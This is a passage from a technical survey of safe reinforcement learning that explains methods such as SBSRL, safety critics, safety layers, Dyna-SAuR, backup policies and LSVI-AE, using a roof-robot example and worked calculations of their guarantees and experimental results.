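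SOOPER also kept its average cost within the limit on all five tasks when the environment added random noise of up to 0.25 in either direction to its actions, which were on a scale from −1 to 1. Its prior policies had trained without noise. This suggests that an agent with a cautious backup policy can withstand noise that might otherwise cause violations, but the noise was not a method of exploration.

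### Checking each policy on many sampled models

Searching every plausible model for the worst case is usually too hard, so ActSafe and SOOPER approximate the worst case by adding a penalty for uncertainty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws M random models from a Gaussian process and requires a policy to be safe in all of them. Its algorithm, SBSRL, adjusts these models as data arrive so that they stay within the confidence bounds.

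With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the real environment. The agent doesn't know which one, so its policy has to satisfy the constraint in every model, with some slack to cover the difference between the closest model and the real environment.

The number of samples that the proof requires can be enormous. It is at least

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−k·B²/2)),

where k is again the number of state variables and B limits how far the true dynamics can differ from the initial model, measured by the norm. The full formula has another term that increases M further. For k = 4 and δ = 0.05, the agent needs at least 8,900 models if B is 2, and almost 200 million if B is 3. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice, but their proof doesn't cover smaller samples.

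SBSRL requires each policy to visit states and actions whose total uncertainty reaches a minimum, rather than giving a bonus for uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this minimum, the agent does no additional exploration. The agent stops exploring when no policy it considers safe meets the minimum, because it has already learned enough about all of them.

Vignola and colleagues prove that SBSRL is safe in every episode with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. They assume that the designer knows B and that at least one policy is safe, with some slack, under every initially plausible model. The result covers only policies connected to such a starting policy by a continuous path of safe ones.

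In simulated pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every training episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model violated the constraint in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes before seeking reward. The requirement to explore made little difference in the first episode because the policy with the highest expected reward already provided enough information.

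A neural-network version also trained a real car to avoid tyres, starting from recorded driving data. Over three runs, this version improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs.

### When neither the model nor the safe region can improve

A better model lets the agent safely explore a larger region, and data from that region improve the model. Yang and colleagues study where this process ends. They define a feasible zone as a set of states and actions from which the agent can stay safe forever under every outcome its model allows.

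Safe equilibrium exploration (SEE) alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from that zone to rule out some of the model's predictions elsewhere. It stops when neither the zone nor the model changes.

Suppose the roof robot is 25 centimetres from the ledge, and its model predicts that an untested push will move it between 10 and 30 centimetres towards the ledge. A similar push moved it 12 centimetres, and the two results can differ by at most 8 centimetres, so the untested push can move it no more than 20 centimetres. If the robot can stay safe after reaching any of the positions still possible, the feasible zone expands to include the push.

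Yang and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without a link between nearby actions, data from inside the zone give no information about actions outside it, so the zone cannot grow. Their method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the agent can start an episode from any state.

They tested SEE on three small simulated systems, in which it never violated a constraint:

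| System | Rounds until the zone stopped growing | Share of the largest possible feasible zone |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass on a line | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The result for the point mass depended heavily on L, the assumed limit on how fast the outcome can change. The true value was 1.73. With L set to 1.90, the agent still found the whole feasible zone, but with L set to 2.00, an overestimate of 16 per cent, it found only about 1 per cent of the zone. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent can explore, without going below the true value, but a designer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop.

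SEE also has to check every combination of state and action. Its computing time can grow with the cube of the number of combinations, so twice as many combinations could take eight times as long. Yang and colleagues suggest neural networks for larger problems but did not test this.

### Reducing the computing time

Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate, because the time for a full update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores running totals for each square of a grid. A new measurement changes only the totals of nearby squares, so the update time doesn't depend on how many measurements the agent already has.

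CoLSafe-MDP assumes that the agent already knows where each move leads, and learns only which squares are safe and how much reward they bring. ActSafe and SOOPER address the harder problem of learning the dynamics. CoLSafe-MDP's safety margin never falls below L times the radius of the neighbourhood it averages over, even with unlimited data.

The paper compares it with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, on a terrain model of Mars where slopes above 29 degrees are unsafe:

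| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward of the learned policy | 0.98 | 0.57 |

The paper also reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 squares as safe, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP. But it describes the grid as 40 by 40, which is 1,600 squares, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. SNO-MDP used a rule that stops exploration early if the best-looking route stays inside the certified area, which may explain part of the difference.

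CoLSafe-MDP needs more exploration steps than SNO-MDP because it expands its safe set more cautiously. This trade-off is good when computing power is scarce, as on a rover, but less attractive when each step takes a long time or wears out the machine.

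## What limits failures when a neural network estimates the danger?

A safety critic is a neural network that predicts the future cost or probability of failure from a state and an action. It needs no model of the dynamics, but early in training its predictions are often too low, so the agent takes dangerous actions. Researchers limit failures by raising the predictions, correcting dangerous actions or handing control to a backup policy. All three approaches reduced failures in experiments, but the methods that came closest to zero failures relied on a separate phase of data collection or pretraining.

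### Training a network on its own predictions

A safety critic Q(s, a) learns from single steps. After each step, the training algorithm moves the prediction towards the target

c + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where c is the cost of the step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ again reduces the weight of later costs. If c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, Q is roughly the probability of failure. A failure ends the episode, so the target for the last step is simply 1.

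Suppose the roof robot falls after three pushes towards the ledge, and its critic initially predicts a risk of 2 per cent for every push. If each update replaces all three predictions with their targets, and we ignore γ, the first update raises the prediction for the third push to 100 per cent. The target for the second push still uses the old prediction for the third, so the prediction for the second push stays at 2 per cent until the second update. The prediction for the first push stays at 2 per cent until the third update, even if that push already made the fall unavoidable. Real networks change their predictions only slightly at each update, so the critic usually takes much longer to predict a high risk for the original mistake.

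### Why the predictions are often too low

The policy also learns from the critic, which creates a bias. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* explains that when an agent violates its constraint, the algorithm changes the policy to reduce the predicted cost. This favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated, which is the optimizer's curse described earlier.

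The targets then pass this error on to earlier steps. If every target is too low by a further 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the predictions in a task that never ends eventually become too low by 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10.

The researchers compared critics' predictions with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. They tested CPO and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty on cost as violations occur. Both algorithms' predictions were consistently too low during training.

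Another cause is that neural networks are continuous functions, as Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert point out in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025). Suppose a critic predicts how many steps the roof robot needs to return to safety. At 50 centimetres from the ledge, the robot can barely stop in time, and the true number is 10. At 49 centimetres it can't stop in time, so the true number is infinite, but a network whose output changes smoothly may predict 11.

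Both problems are likely to be worst in states the agent has rarely visited. The critic's errors are larger there, and most of its training data come from steps that didn't lead to failure, so it may predict low risk by default. The comparison with 1,000 episodes doesn't separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones, so it doesn't test this directly.

A simple remedy for underestimating danger is to train two critics and use the higher prediction. In tests on two navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. The researchers attribute the remaining bias to correlated errors in the two networks.

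### Raising the predicted risk

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, instead changed the training objective so that the critic overestimates risk. Their critic minimises

α·(average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the policy's actions) + ½·average (Q − target)².

The first term, weighted by α, rewards the critic for predicting higher risk for actions the current policy would choose than for those in the data. The second term is the usual prediction error.

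If the critic could store a separate number for every state and action, the minimum would be

Q = target + α·(p/q − 1),

where p is the probability that the current policy chooses the action and q is the action's share of the recorded data for that state. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, an action with p = 20 per cent and q = 10 per cent has its predicted risk raised by 0.5. An action with p = 5 per cent and q = 10 per cent has it lowered by 0.25. The critic is therefore most pessimistic about actions that the policy has begun to favour but has rarely tried.

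At the start of training, almost all the data come from the current policy, so p and q are similar and the first term adds little. The pessimism grows later, as the policy changes.

Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the predicted risk is at most

ε = (1 − γ)·(χ − f),

where χ is the accepted probability of failure per episode and f is the failure rate in the previous round of training. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

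With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and f = 0.01, ε is 0.0002. If f is above 0.03, ε is negative, so no action can pass unless the critic predicts a negative risk. The agent then always takes the action with the lowest predicted risk among its 100 candidates. This is likely to happen early in training, when failures are common. Only the ranking of the actions then matters, so raising all the predictions by the same amount would not make the agent safer.

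Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The method reduced the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods and earned similar or better rewards. CPO and a method with 20 ordinary safety critics also reached almost zero failures, but later in training.

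Even with χ set to 0, the agent failed quite a few times at first. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures to the critic's large early errors. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

Performance was almost the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. This makes the method easy to tune, but it also makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from the pessimism and how much from the resampling.

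### Remembering costly states

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* presents MICE, which raises the predicted cost only near states that have already proved costly. It stores the costly states that the previous version of the policy visited. When the agent enters a new state, MICE finds the 10 nearest stored states and calculates an extra cost

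e = √(Σ 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)).

If all 10 stored states are identical to the new one, e is about 3.2. If they are all at a distance of 0.1, e is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. MICE then rescales e, multiplies it by an adjustable weight β, and adds the result to the critic's target.

The algorithm compares the critic's predictions with the costs the agent incurs. It increases β if the predictions are too low and decreases it if they are too high. The formula also multiplies β by γⁿ at the n-th update, so the extra cost fades as training continues. With γ = 0.99 and no errors to correct, β would fall below 1 per cent of its initial value after 30 updates.

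The researchers compared MICE with four other algorithms on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. They trained each algorithm six times per task, for 10 million steps each time. MICE significantly reduced violations on the navigation tasks while earning similar or more reward. On the running tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The paper presents these results as curves and does not count individual violations.

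In another test, the researchers replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 in every state. The agent earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Adding the same cost everywhere therefore works less well than adding cost near known dangers.

MICE can't flag a kind of danger the agent has never encountered. Its memory starts empty, so it can't help prevent the first visits to costly states. The proof that the critic's predictions become correct also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones.

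### How much the guarantees promise

Both papers limit how much the policy can change in one update and prove a bound of the same kind. Leaving out sampling error, the expected cost of the new policy is at most

limit − m + √(2δ)·γ·A/(1 − γ)².

Here m is the reduction due to the raised predictions, and δ is the largest permitted change in the policy. A is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any state.

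With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which both papers use in their experiments, the last term is 1,400 times A. The cost limit for MICE was 25, and an A of 0.1 would add 140 to it before m is subtracted. For the conservative critic, A is guaranteed only to be at most 2. At that value, the critic would have to overestimate risk by more than 28 on average to keep the bound at or below the limit. This is impossible because Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap its predictions at 1.

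The bounds show that more pessimism and smaller policy changes help limit failures, but with these settings the bounds can be too loose to guarantee safe training. The evidence for both methods therefore comes from the experiments.

### Correcting the action

With pessimistic critics, the agent still chooses among the actions its policy proposes. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) instead adds a safety layer that replaces a dangerous action with the nearest one it predicts to be safe. The layer's neural network predicts only the next step, so it avoids the errors that build up when a critic learns from its own predictions.

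The network takes the state as input and outputs a vector g, which describes how strongly each part of the action affects a measured quantity such as temperature or the distance to a wall. If z is the current value of that quantity, the prediction for the next step is z + gᵀa. When the proposed action a would take this above the limit, the layer changes it to

a − λg, with λ = (z + gᵀa − limit)/(gᵀg).

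Suppose the roof robot is 0.8 metres along a line towards the ledge and must not go beyond 1 metre. It has two motors, and g is (0.3, 0.4). If the policy proposes the action (0.5, 0.5), the predicted position is 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.15 metres, which is 0.15 too far. Since gᵀg is 0.25, λ is 0.6, and the corrected action is (0.32, 0.26). The predicted position is then exactly 1 metre.

The formula is exact only if at most one constraint requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest. They had no problems near corners. In their simulations, an agent with the layer never violated a constraint during training and learned faster than one without it.

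The tasks suited a method that looks only one step ahead. A robot that travels at 1 metre per second and acts ten times a second moves 10 centimetres per step. A one-step prediction would show it crossing the ledge only once it was about 10 centimetres away, but the robot in the earlier braking example needs 50 centimetres to stop. Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by keeping the agent a small distance from each limit. This distance has to be larger for machines that move faster or have weaker brakes.

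### Learning the correction during training

Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm by Eisele and colleagues, also corrects actions, but it learns to look further ahead. It trains a safety filter inside a learned model of the dynamics, so the filter's mistakes during training do no harm.

The filter divides the possible actions into an allowed side and a forbidden side, and replaces any forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. A network sets this division in each state by producing a vector u with a length between 0 and 1. The direction of u determines which side is allowed, and a longer u forbids more actions. With a single motor, a length of 0.25 allows 75 per cent of the actions and a length of 0.9 allows 10 per cent.

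In the model's simulations, the filter earns 1 point for each step that is safe and predicted with enough certainty. If a step fails either condition, the filter loses 100 points and the simulated episode ends. Entering an unfamiliar state therefore counts as a failure, even if the state is safe. A further penalty on the length of u discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

The agent then trains its policy with the filter in place and collects 40,000 steps in the real environment. These data improve the model, so the next filter can allow more actions. The filter applies the pessimism of ActSafe and SOOPER in another form, because it requires an action to be both safe and predictable.

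Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three other algorithms in 10 runs per task. On a task where a cart had to carry an upright pole almost to the end of its track, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run. On this task and on Walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than any other algorithm, including one that learned a similar filter by acting in the environment. Among the safe methods, it earned the most reward on the cart task and about as much as the best on Walker, but an algorithm without any safety mechanism earned more on both.

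The researchers also removed parts of the filter's design:

| Change | Cart | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the division with unrestricted numbers instead of u | No reliable filter | Most failures and lowest reward |
| Remove the penalty for forbidding too much | Still safe, but less reward | More failures and less reward |
| Start practice only from normal starting states | More failures and slightly less reward | More failures and less reward |

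The last row shows the value of practising near danger. In the full method, many simulated episodes start shortly before an earlier failure (10 to 50 steps before, on the cart task), so the filter can learn which states it can still rescue the agent from. Other episodes start from states where the agent earned high reward, so that the filter doesn't block useful behaviour there.

The filter's safety depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty. Eisele and colleagues checked these estimates on the cart task by comparing the model's predictions with the true next state on two grids of test states. Wherever the model counted as certain, its error was below 0.01. It was also accurate in a much larger area, so the filter was more cautious than necessary. They did not report this check for Walker, where the region of certainty also grew less during training.

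### Handing over to a backup policy

The third approach replaces the agent's action with one from a separate, safer policy, as in SafeExplorer, SOOPER, PI-SRL and some of the experiments by Daoudi and colleagues. The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the safer policy.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues make this decision with safety critics. They train a safety policy in simulation, then keep it fixed while a second policy learns to reach goals. One set of critics predicts how many steps the safety policy would need to reach a calm state, such as an upright pole with little movement. Another set predicts how close the machine would come to a limit on the way there. The training target for this second set uses the worst value along the path instead of a sum, so later safe steps can't offset a dangerous one.

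Each critic predicts a range of possible outcomes, and the agent uses the average of the worst 10 per cent. In a task where a cart must balance a pole, the safety policy takes over when the predicted recovery time exceeds 70 steps or the machine would come too close to a limit. The goal policy resumes when the predicted time falls below 30 steps.

These thresholds strongly affect both safety and learning. On the cart task, setting both to 30 prevented failures in every run, but the agent learned to reach few goals. Setting both to 70 let it reach more goals but caused many failures. Setting one to 70 and the other to 30 was the best compromise. On a simulated drone, however, two different thresholds led to more failures than two equal ones.

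With the best settings, the cart made between 0 and 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and the drone made at most 7 in 1 million. Both made far more with a standard algorithm that had no safety policy. The cart reached about 70 per cent of its goals, compared with 98 per cent under the standard algorithm, partly because the safety policy kept it away from goals near the ends of the track. The drone reached a similar share of its goals with either method.

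### Why the remaining mistakes happened

The number of mistakes on the cart task depended strongly on the safety policy. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pretrained four safety policies with the same method but different random starting points, then used each in three runs. One policy allowed no mistakes in any of its runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. Producing one reliable safety policy therefore doesn't guarantee that the same method will produce another.

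In every failure on the cart task with thresholds of 70 and 30, the safety policy was already in control. The critics had detected the danger, but too late for the safety policy to prevent the failure.

In a typical case, the critics' estimates differed widely just before the failure. The researchers take this as a sign that the safety policy had little training in such states. The goal policy aims for different states from the safety policy, so it can lead the machine into states that were rare during pretraining. The critics' disagreement also rose and fell as control switched between the two policies.

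They suggest two remedies, neither of which they tested. The agent could hand over control earlier when its critics disagree, but this would help only if the critics disagree early enough. Alternatively, the agent could keep training the safety policy during exploration.

### What each method needs before training

The methods differ in how much they need to know about danger before training starts:

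| Method | What it needs beforehand | Failures it reports during training |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative critic | No data, only a signal when the agent fails | Up to 50% fewer than earlier methods |
| MICE | No data, only a measured cost | Fewer violations than other methods, no counts |
| Safety layer | 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, or existing records | None |
| Dyna-SAuR | 30,000 recorded steps for the cart, 4 million for Walker | At most 1 per run on the cart |
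| Pretrained safety policy | 2 million simulated steps for the cart, 2.5 million for the drone | 0 to 27 on the cart, at most 7 on the drone |

The two cart tasks had different goals and limits, so their failure counts are not directly comparable. The last column also leaves out any failures during preparation. In Dalal and colleagues' experiments, an episode of random actions ended when the agent violated a constraint, so the 1,000 episodes could have included up to 1,000 violations.

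Dyna-SAuR's initial data came from a controller that could already balance the machine, with noise added to its actions and every second action replaced by a random one. The data have to cover many different actions because the filter has to predict the result of any action it allows. This is why Walker, which has six motors, needed so much more data than the cart. The other algorithms received the same data or an equal number of uncounted practice steps, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

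Dalal et al. and Eisele et al. point out that existing records could replace this phase. A data centre or factory may have years of such records, although cautious operators may rarely have tried the actions the agent needs to learn about. The method of Pecqueux-Guézénec et al. requires a simulator that can start from any state, and they tested their agents only in simulation.

The conservative critic and MICE can start without data, but they then have to learn about danger by experiencing failures. For tasks such as driving, where those failures would do too much damage, the MICE paper suggests filling the memory from existing records. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving their agent 1,000 recorded steps in the car task, each labelled as safe or unsafe. Failures during training fell significantly, and every other algorithm they tested also failed less often with these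 data, so even a small set of labelled examples can help at the start.

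## Can early aggressive exploration be the safer choice?

An agent that knows no safe action can't rely on caution, because any action it takes might be unsafe. Wei, Liu and Ying argue that such an agent should try promising actions early, so that it soon learns which ones to avoid. Their argument works when violations do limited harm, but fails when a single violation can end training. It is also weaker when the agent already knows a safe action to start from.

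### The case for trying doubtful actions early

Suppose the roof robot starts in an unfamiliar place with no baseline policy or data. If it accepts only actions that are safe in the worst case, its estimated safe set is empty. It still has to do something at every step, and even standing still may be dangerous if other machines use the same path.

Wei and colleagues study the case where every state has at least one safe action, but the agent doesn't know which one. Some violations are then unavoidable, but an agent that tests the alternatives early can use the results in every later episode.

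Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, chooses the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − Z·max(g(s, a), 0).

Here Q is an optimistic estimate of future reward, g is an optimistic estimate of the action's cost minus the limit, and Z is a penalty. The agent calculates g by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from the predicted cost, whereas SafeOpt and similar methods add such a margin.

Suppose the short route beside the ledge has a Q of 10 and a longer, safe route has a Q of 7. The robot predicts that the short route exceeds the cost limit by 0.3, with a margin of 0.5. It subtracts the margin to get an optimistic g of −0.2, so there is no penalty and it takes the short route. A pessimistic agent would add the margin, get 0.8, and never try the short route.

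After several trips, the prediction is still 0.3 but the margin has shrunk to 0.1, so g is 0.2. The short route now scores 10 − 0.2Z. If Z is 10, it scores 8 and the robot still takes it, but if Z is above 15, the robot switches to the longer route. If the trips had shown that the short route was safe, the robot would have kept using it.

LSVI-AE increases Z by the size of each violation. It also sets a minimum for Z that rises by 1 every episode, so the penalty keeps growing even if violations are rare.

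A common alternative lets safe steps reduce the penalty again. It therefore controls the soft violation described earlier, while LSVI-AE targets the hard violation.

### Why total violations grow slowly

LSVI-AE never penalizes the best safe action, because that action's true g is at most zero and the optimistic estimate is even lower. The agent therefore chooses an action with a positive estimated g only if the extra reward it expects outweighs the penalty Z·g. Rewards are bounded and Z is at least roughly the episode number k, so the estimated violations the agent accepts shrink as 1/k. Over K episodes of H steps, they total at most 2H²·log K.

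The remaining violations come from actions whose cost the agent underestimated. The margin for an action shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n tries, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is about 2√n, so the total margin over n tries grows roughly as √n. For costs that are linear in d known features, Wei and colleagues state a bound on total violation of order H√(dK), ignoring logarithms. With a Gaussian process, the bound is of order Hγ√K, where γ measures how much the agent can learn about the cost from the data and grows with K.

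In the linear case, as with the √K bound described earlier, increasing the number of episodes from 100 to 10,000 raises the bound on total violation tenfold but cuts the bound per episode to a tenth.

To see when this is an advantage, compare two imaginary agents whose violations all have size 1. The aggressive one violates the constraint with probability 1/√k in episode k. The other always adds the same noise to a safe action and violates the constraint in 2.3 per cent of episodes:

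| Episodes | Expected violations, aggressive agent | Expected violations, constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 230 |

The aggressive agent has the lower total only after about 7,400 episodes. In a shorter run, its early violations never pay off.

### Could any algorithm do better?

Wei and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(HK), which grows with K at the same rate as their upper bound. They construct a problem in which each state has one safe action, with a cost exactly at the limit, and every other action exceeds the limit by 1. The actions have almost the same transition probabilities, so they are hard to tell apart by where they lead.

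The proof appears to have a gap, because it doesn't account for what the agent learns from the costs. If the agent can see whether an action costs 0 or 1, it can try each action at most once in each state and then avoid the unsafe ones. Its total violation would then stop growing, no matter how long it trained.

Total violation could still plausibly grow with √K when cost measurements are noisy. Suppose one action is 0.01 above the limit, another is 0.01 below it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The agent needs on the order of 10,000 measurements to tell them apart. If it picks the wrong one half the time until then, its total violation is 0.5 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 50, or half of √10,000. Halving both distances from the limit quadruples the number of measurements and doubles the total. In this example, the total grows through many tiny violations, not repeated serious ones such as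 falls from a roof.

### What the experiment tested

Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on a simulated frozen lake, a 10-by-10 grid with hazards. The agent had 15 steps per episode to reach a goal, and slipped sideways 10 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 episodes, LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as LSVI, an algorithm that ignores the constraint, and had much lower costs. A version with the common penalty described above learned little and reduced costs less. After 500 episodes, LSVI-AE had found the best route and largely stopped taking unsafe actions.

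The experiment shows that the growing penalty works better than the common one. It does not show that aggressive exploration causes fewer violations than caution, because none of the algorithms compared was cautious. The paper also presents its results as curves and does not count violations in the early and late parts of training.

The theoretical bound says little about an experiment of this size. The formula in the proof, with a 5 per cent chance that the cost bounds fail, gives a total of about 2.7 million. But 15,000 steps with a violation of at most 1 each can't add up to more than 15,000. (The proof seems to contain an extra factor of √d, which is 20 here, but the bound is far too large even without it.)

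The constraint was also lenient. Hitting a hazard had a cost of 1 and a safe move had a cost of −1, and the theory applies the limit of zero to the expected cost. If the cost depends on where the agent lands, an action with a 40 per cent chance of hitting a hazard has an expected cost of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it counts as safe.

### How much damage does learning require?

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, also assume no known safe action. In their simplest setting, each unsafe action causes damage with some fixed probability, and the agent drops an action the first time it causes damage. An action with damage probability μ takes 1/μ tries on average to cause damage, so the expected number of times the agent takes unsafe actions, which they call exposure, is at most the sum of 1/μ over those actions.

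Suppose three unsafe actions cause damage 50, 10 and 1 per cent of the time, and the agent drops each action the first time it causes damage. On average, the agent needs 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 tries to drop all three, and there are at most three incidents.

This limit holds regardless of the order in which the agent tries the actions. Trying them all early makes the damage happen sooner without reducing it, and an agent that settles on a good safe action before trying the rest may incur less. Early exploration can lower the total damage only if the agent would otherwise keep repeating a harmful action, or if the result of one action also helps it identify other harmful ones.

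Wide exploration finds the unsafe actions sooner. Suppose five of 20 actions are unsafe, each with a damage probability of at least 10 per cent. An agent that chooses uniformly among the remaining actions needs at most about 320 tries on average to find all five, according to the bound. If the guaranteed minimum chance of trying each remaining action is a tenth as large, the bound rises to about 3,200.

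The agent needs more evidence if occasional damage is acceptable. Suppose it must drop actions that cause damage more than 10 per cent of the time, with at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly dropping an action that causes damage 5 per cent of the time or less. The bound is then about 146 tries for each unsafe action. If the same 5 per cent limit must also hold for actions that cause damage up to 8 per cent of the time, the bound rises to about 1,180 tries.

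In problems with states, damage may appear several steps after the mistake. Castellano and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds every unsafe combination of state and action in a finite expected number of samples. Their bound on this number is proportional to L + 1, where L is the longest delay in steps, so a delay of three steps makes the bound four times as large as it would be with no delay. The algorithm must be able to try any action in any state on request, which usually requires a simulator.

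### What changes when a safe policy is known

For linear costs, the method of Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang described earlier has a regret bound of the same order as LSVI-AE's, but it uses actions known to be safe to avoid violations with high probability. Safe-LUCB similarly relies on a small set of actions certified as safe. When such actions are known, the agent has little reason to accept the violations that LSVI-AE incurs.

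A known safe policy can even allow aggressive exploration from the first episode. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that pursue several rewards at once, such as speed and low energy use. Their algorithm proposes a new policy using optimistic estimates of reward and cost. It then runs the known safe policy instead with probability

ψ = (C − limit) / (C − γ),

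where C is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost and γ is the cost of the safe policy. If C is within the limit, ψ is zero.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps that cost at most 1 each, the limit is 10, and the safe policy costs 4. The agent knows nothing at first, so C is 20 and the agent follows the safe policy with probability ψ = 10/16, or 62.5 per cent. Otherwise, it takes uniformly random actions for the whole first episode. The expected cost is at most 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 20 = 10, so the agent satisfies the constraint.

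This guarantee holds only on average, as with the earlier random choice between treatments, and an episode of random actions can still have a cost of 20.

Li and colleagues also analyse an agent that knows the safe policy but not its cost. The agent first runs this policy until it has measured how far the policy's cost falls below the limit. In the example above, with one constraint, 10,000 planned episodes and a 5 per cent chance of error, this phase takes at most about 1,200 episodes. With high probability, the agent avoids violations throughout.

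If the agent doesn't know a safe policy, it starts with an estimation phase in which it ignores reward and searches for one. Violations can occur only in this phase, so the bound on their total doesn't grow with the length of training. This improves on √K growth, but it requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with slack. The result doesn't conflict with the lower bound of Wei and colleagues, because their problem has no slack and their constraint applies to each action separately.

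The estimation phase can be extremely long. The bound on its length is proportional to 1/slack² and depends on the size of the problem. With 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and a slack of 6, the bound is about 180 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The paper has no experiments showing how long the phase lasts in practice.

### Spending a limited amount of risk

Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, point out that a safe policy tends to avoid the edge of the estimated safe set, so if the agent overestimates the danger there, it may never correct the mistake. They therefore explore with a second policy, the most aggressive one that keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a tolerance α.

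In their example, an agent moves along a row of five squares. It knows that moving left from any of the first three is safe, but it has never visited the last two and assumes they are unsafe. On the third square, it moves right with probability α and left otherwise. Even if the fourth square is deadly, the risk is at most α. If the agent goes there and returns safely, it can add that square to the safe set.

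For longer tasks, the method spreads the unused risk over the episode. If the current policy has a 5 per cent risk of failure, the tolerance is 20 per cent, and an episode lasts 100 steps on average, the exploratory policy may add about 0.15 percentage points of risk per step. (The method uses the smallest such allowance over all states in the safe set.)

Huh and Yang tested this with a tolerance of 20 per cent. On a simple task of controlling position and speed, the method identified 44 per cent of the true safe set on average, compared with 34 per cent for ordinary Q-learning. On a simulated robot arm, it wrongly classified 4.1 per cent of all states as safe, compared with 7.3 per cent for Q-learning. Results on the arm varied widely between runs because the exploratory policy sometimes stopped exploring.

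The robot arm used the safer policy at first and gradually switched to the exploratory one over the first half of training. The safer policy also took over whenever fewer than 80 of the last 100 episodes had been safe. The improvement is therefore evidence for taking controlled risks once the agent has some data, not for exploring aggressively from the start.

The theoretical guarantee holds only with a safe baseline policy and no approximation error in the estimates. The tolerance applies to each episode, not to the whole run, so ten episodes with a 20 per cent risk each have an 89 per cent chance of at least one failure.

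### When an error cannot be repaired

Errors are recoverable in LSVI-AE because it assumes that no single violation can exceed a fixed size and that every state has a safe action, so the agent can always stop violating the constraint at the next step. The second assumption fails for the roof robot when it is 30 centimetres from the ledge and needs 50 to stop.

The timing of violations matters if they can end training. Suppose each violation by the two imaginary agents has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot. Out of 10,000 planned episodes, the aggressive agent completes about 3,000 on average and the agent with constant noise about 3,900. The aggressive agent would have had fewer violations over the full run, but most of them come early, when destroying the robot cuts off more of the planned training.

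*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent whose losses have no upper limit. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy that works well in familiar situations. Committing earns at most 1. The reward changes at a limited rate as the situation changes, so the possible loss from committing grows with the distance from familiar situations.

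Always committing in the first round can provably make the expected loss infinite. For example, suppose the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance and, for any R above 1, the distance exceeds R with probability 1/R. Half the time the agent loses less than 1, but very large losses are common enough to make the average infinite, and later successes can't compensate for this.

Caution can also lead to high regret. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and every situation is at a distance of 1,000. The agent knows only that committing either always earns 1 or always loses 999. It may lose 999 if it commits once to find out, but it may miss a total reward of 1,000 if it never commits. Liaw and Plaut prove that in such cases no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

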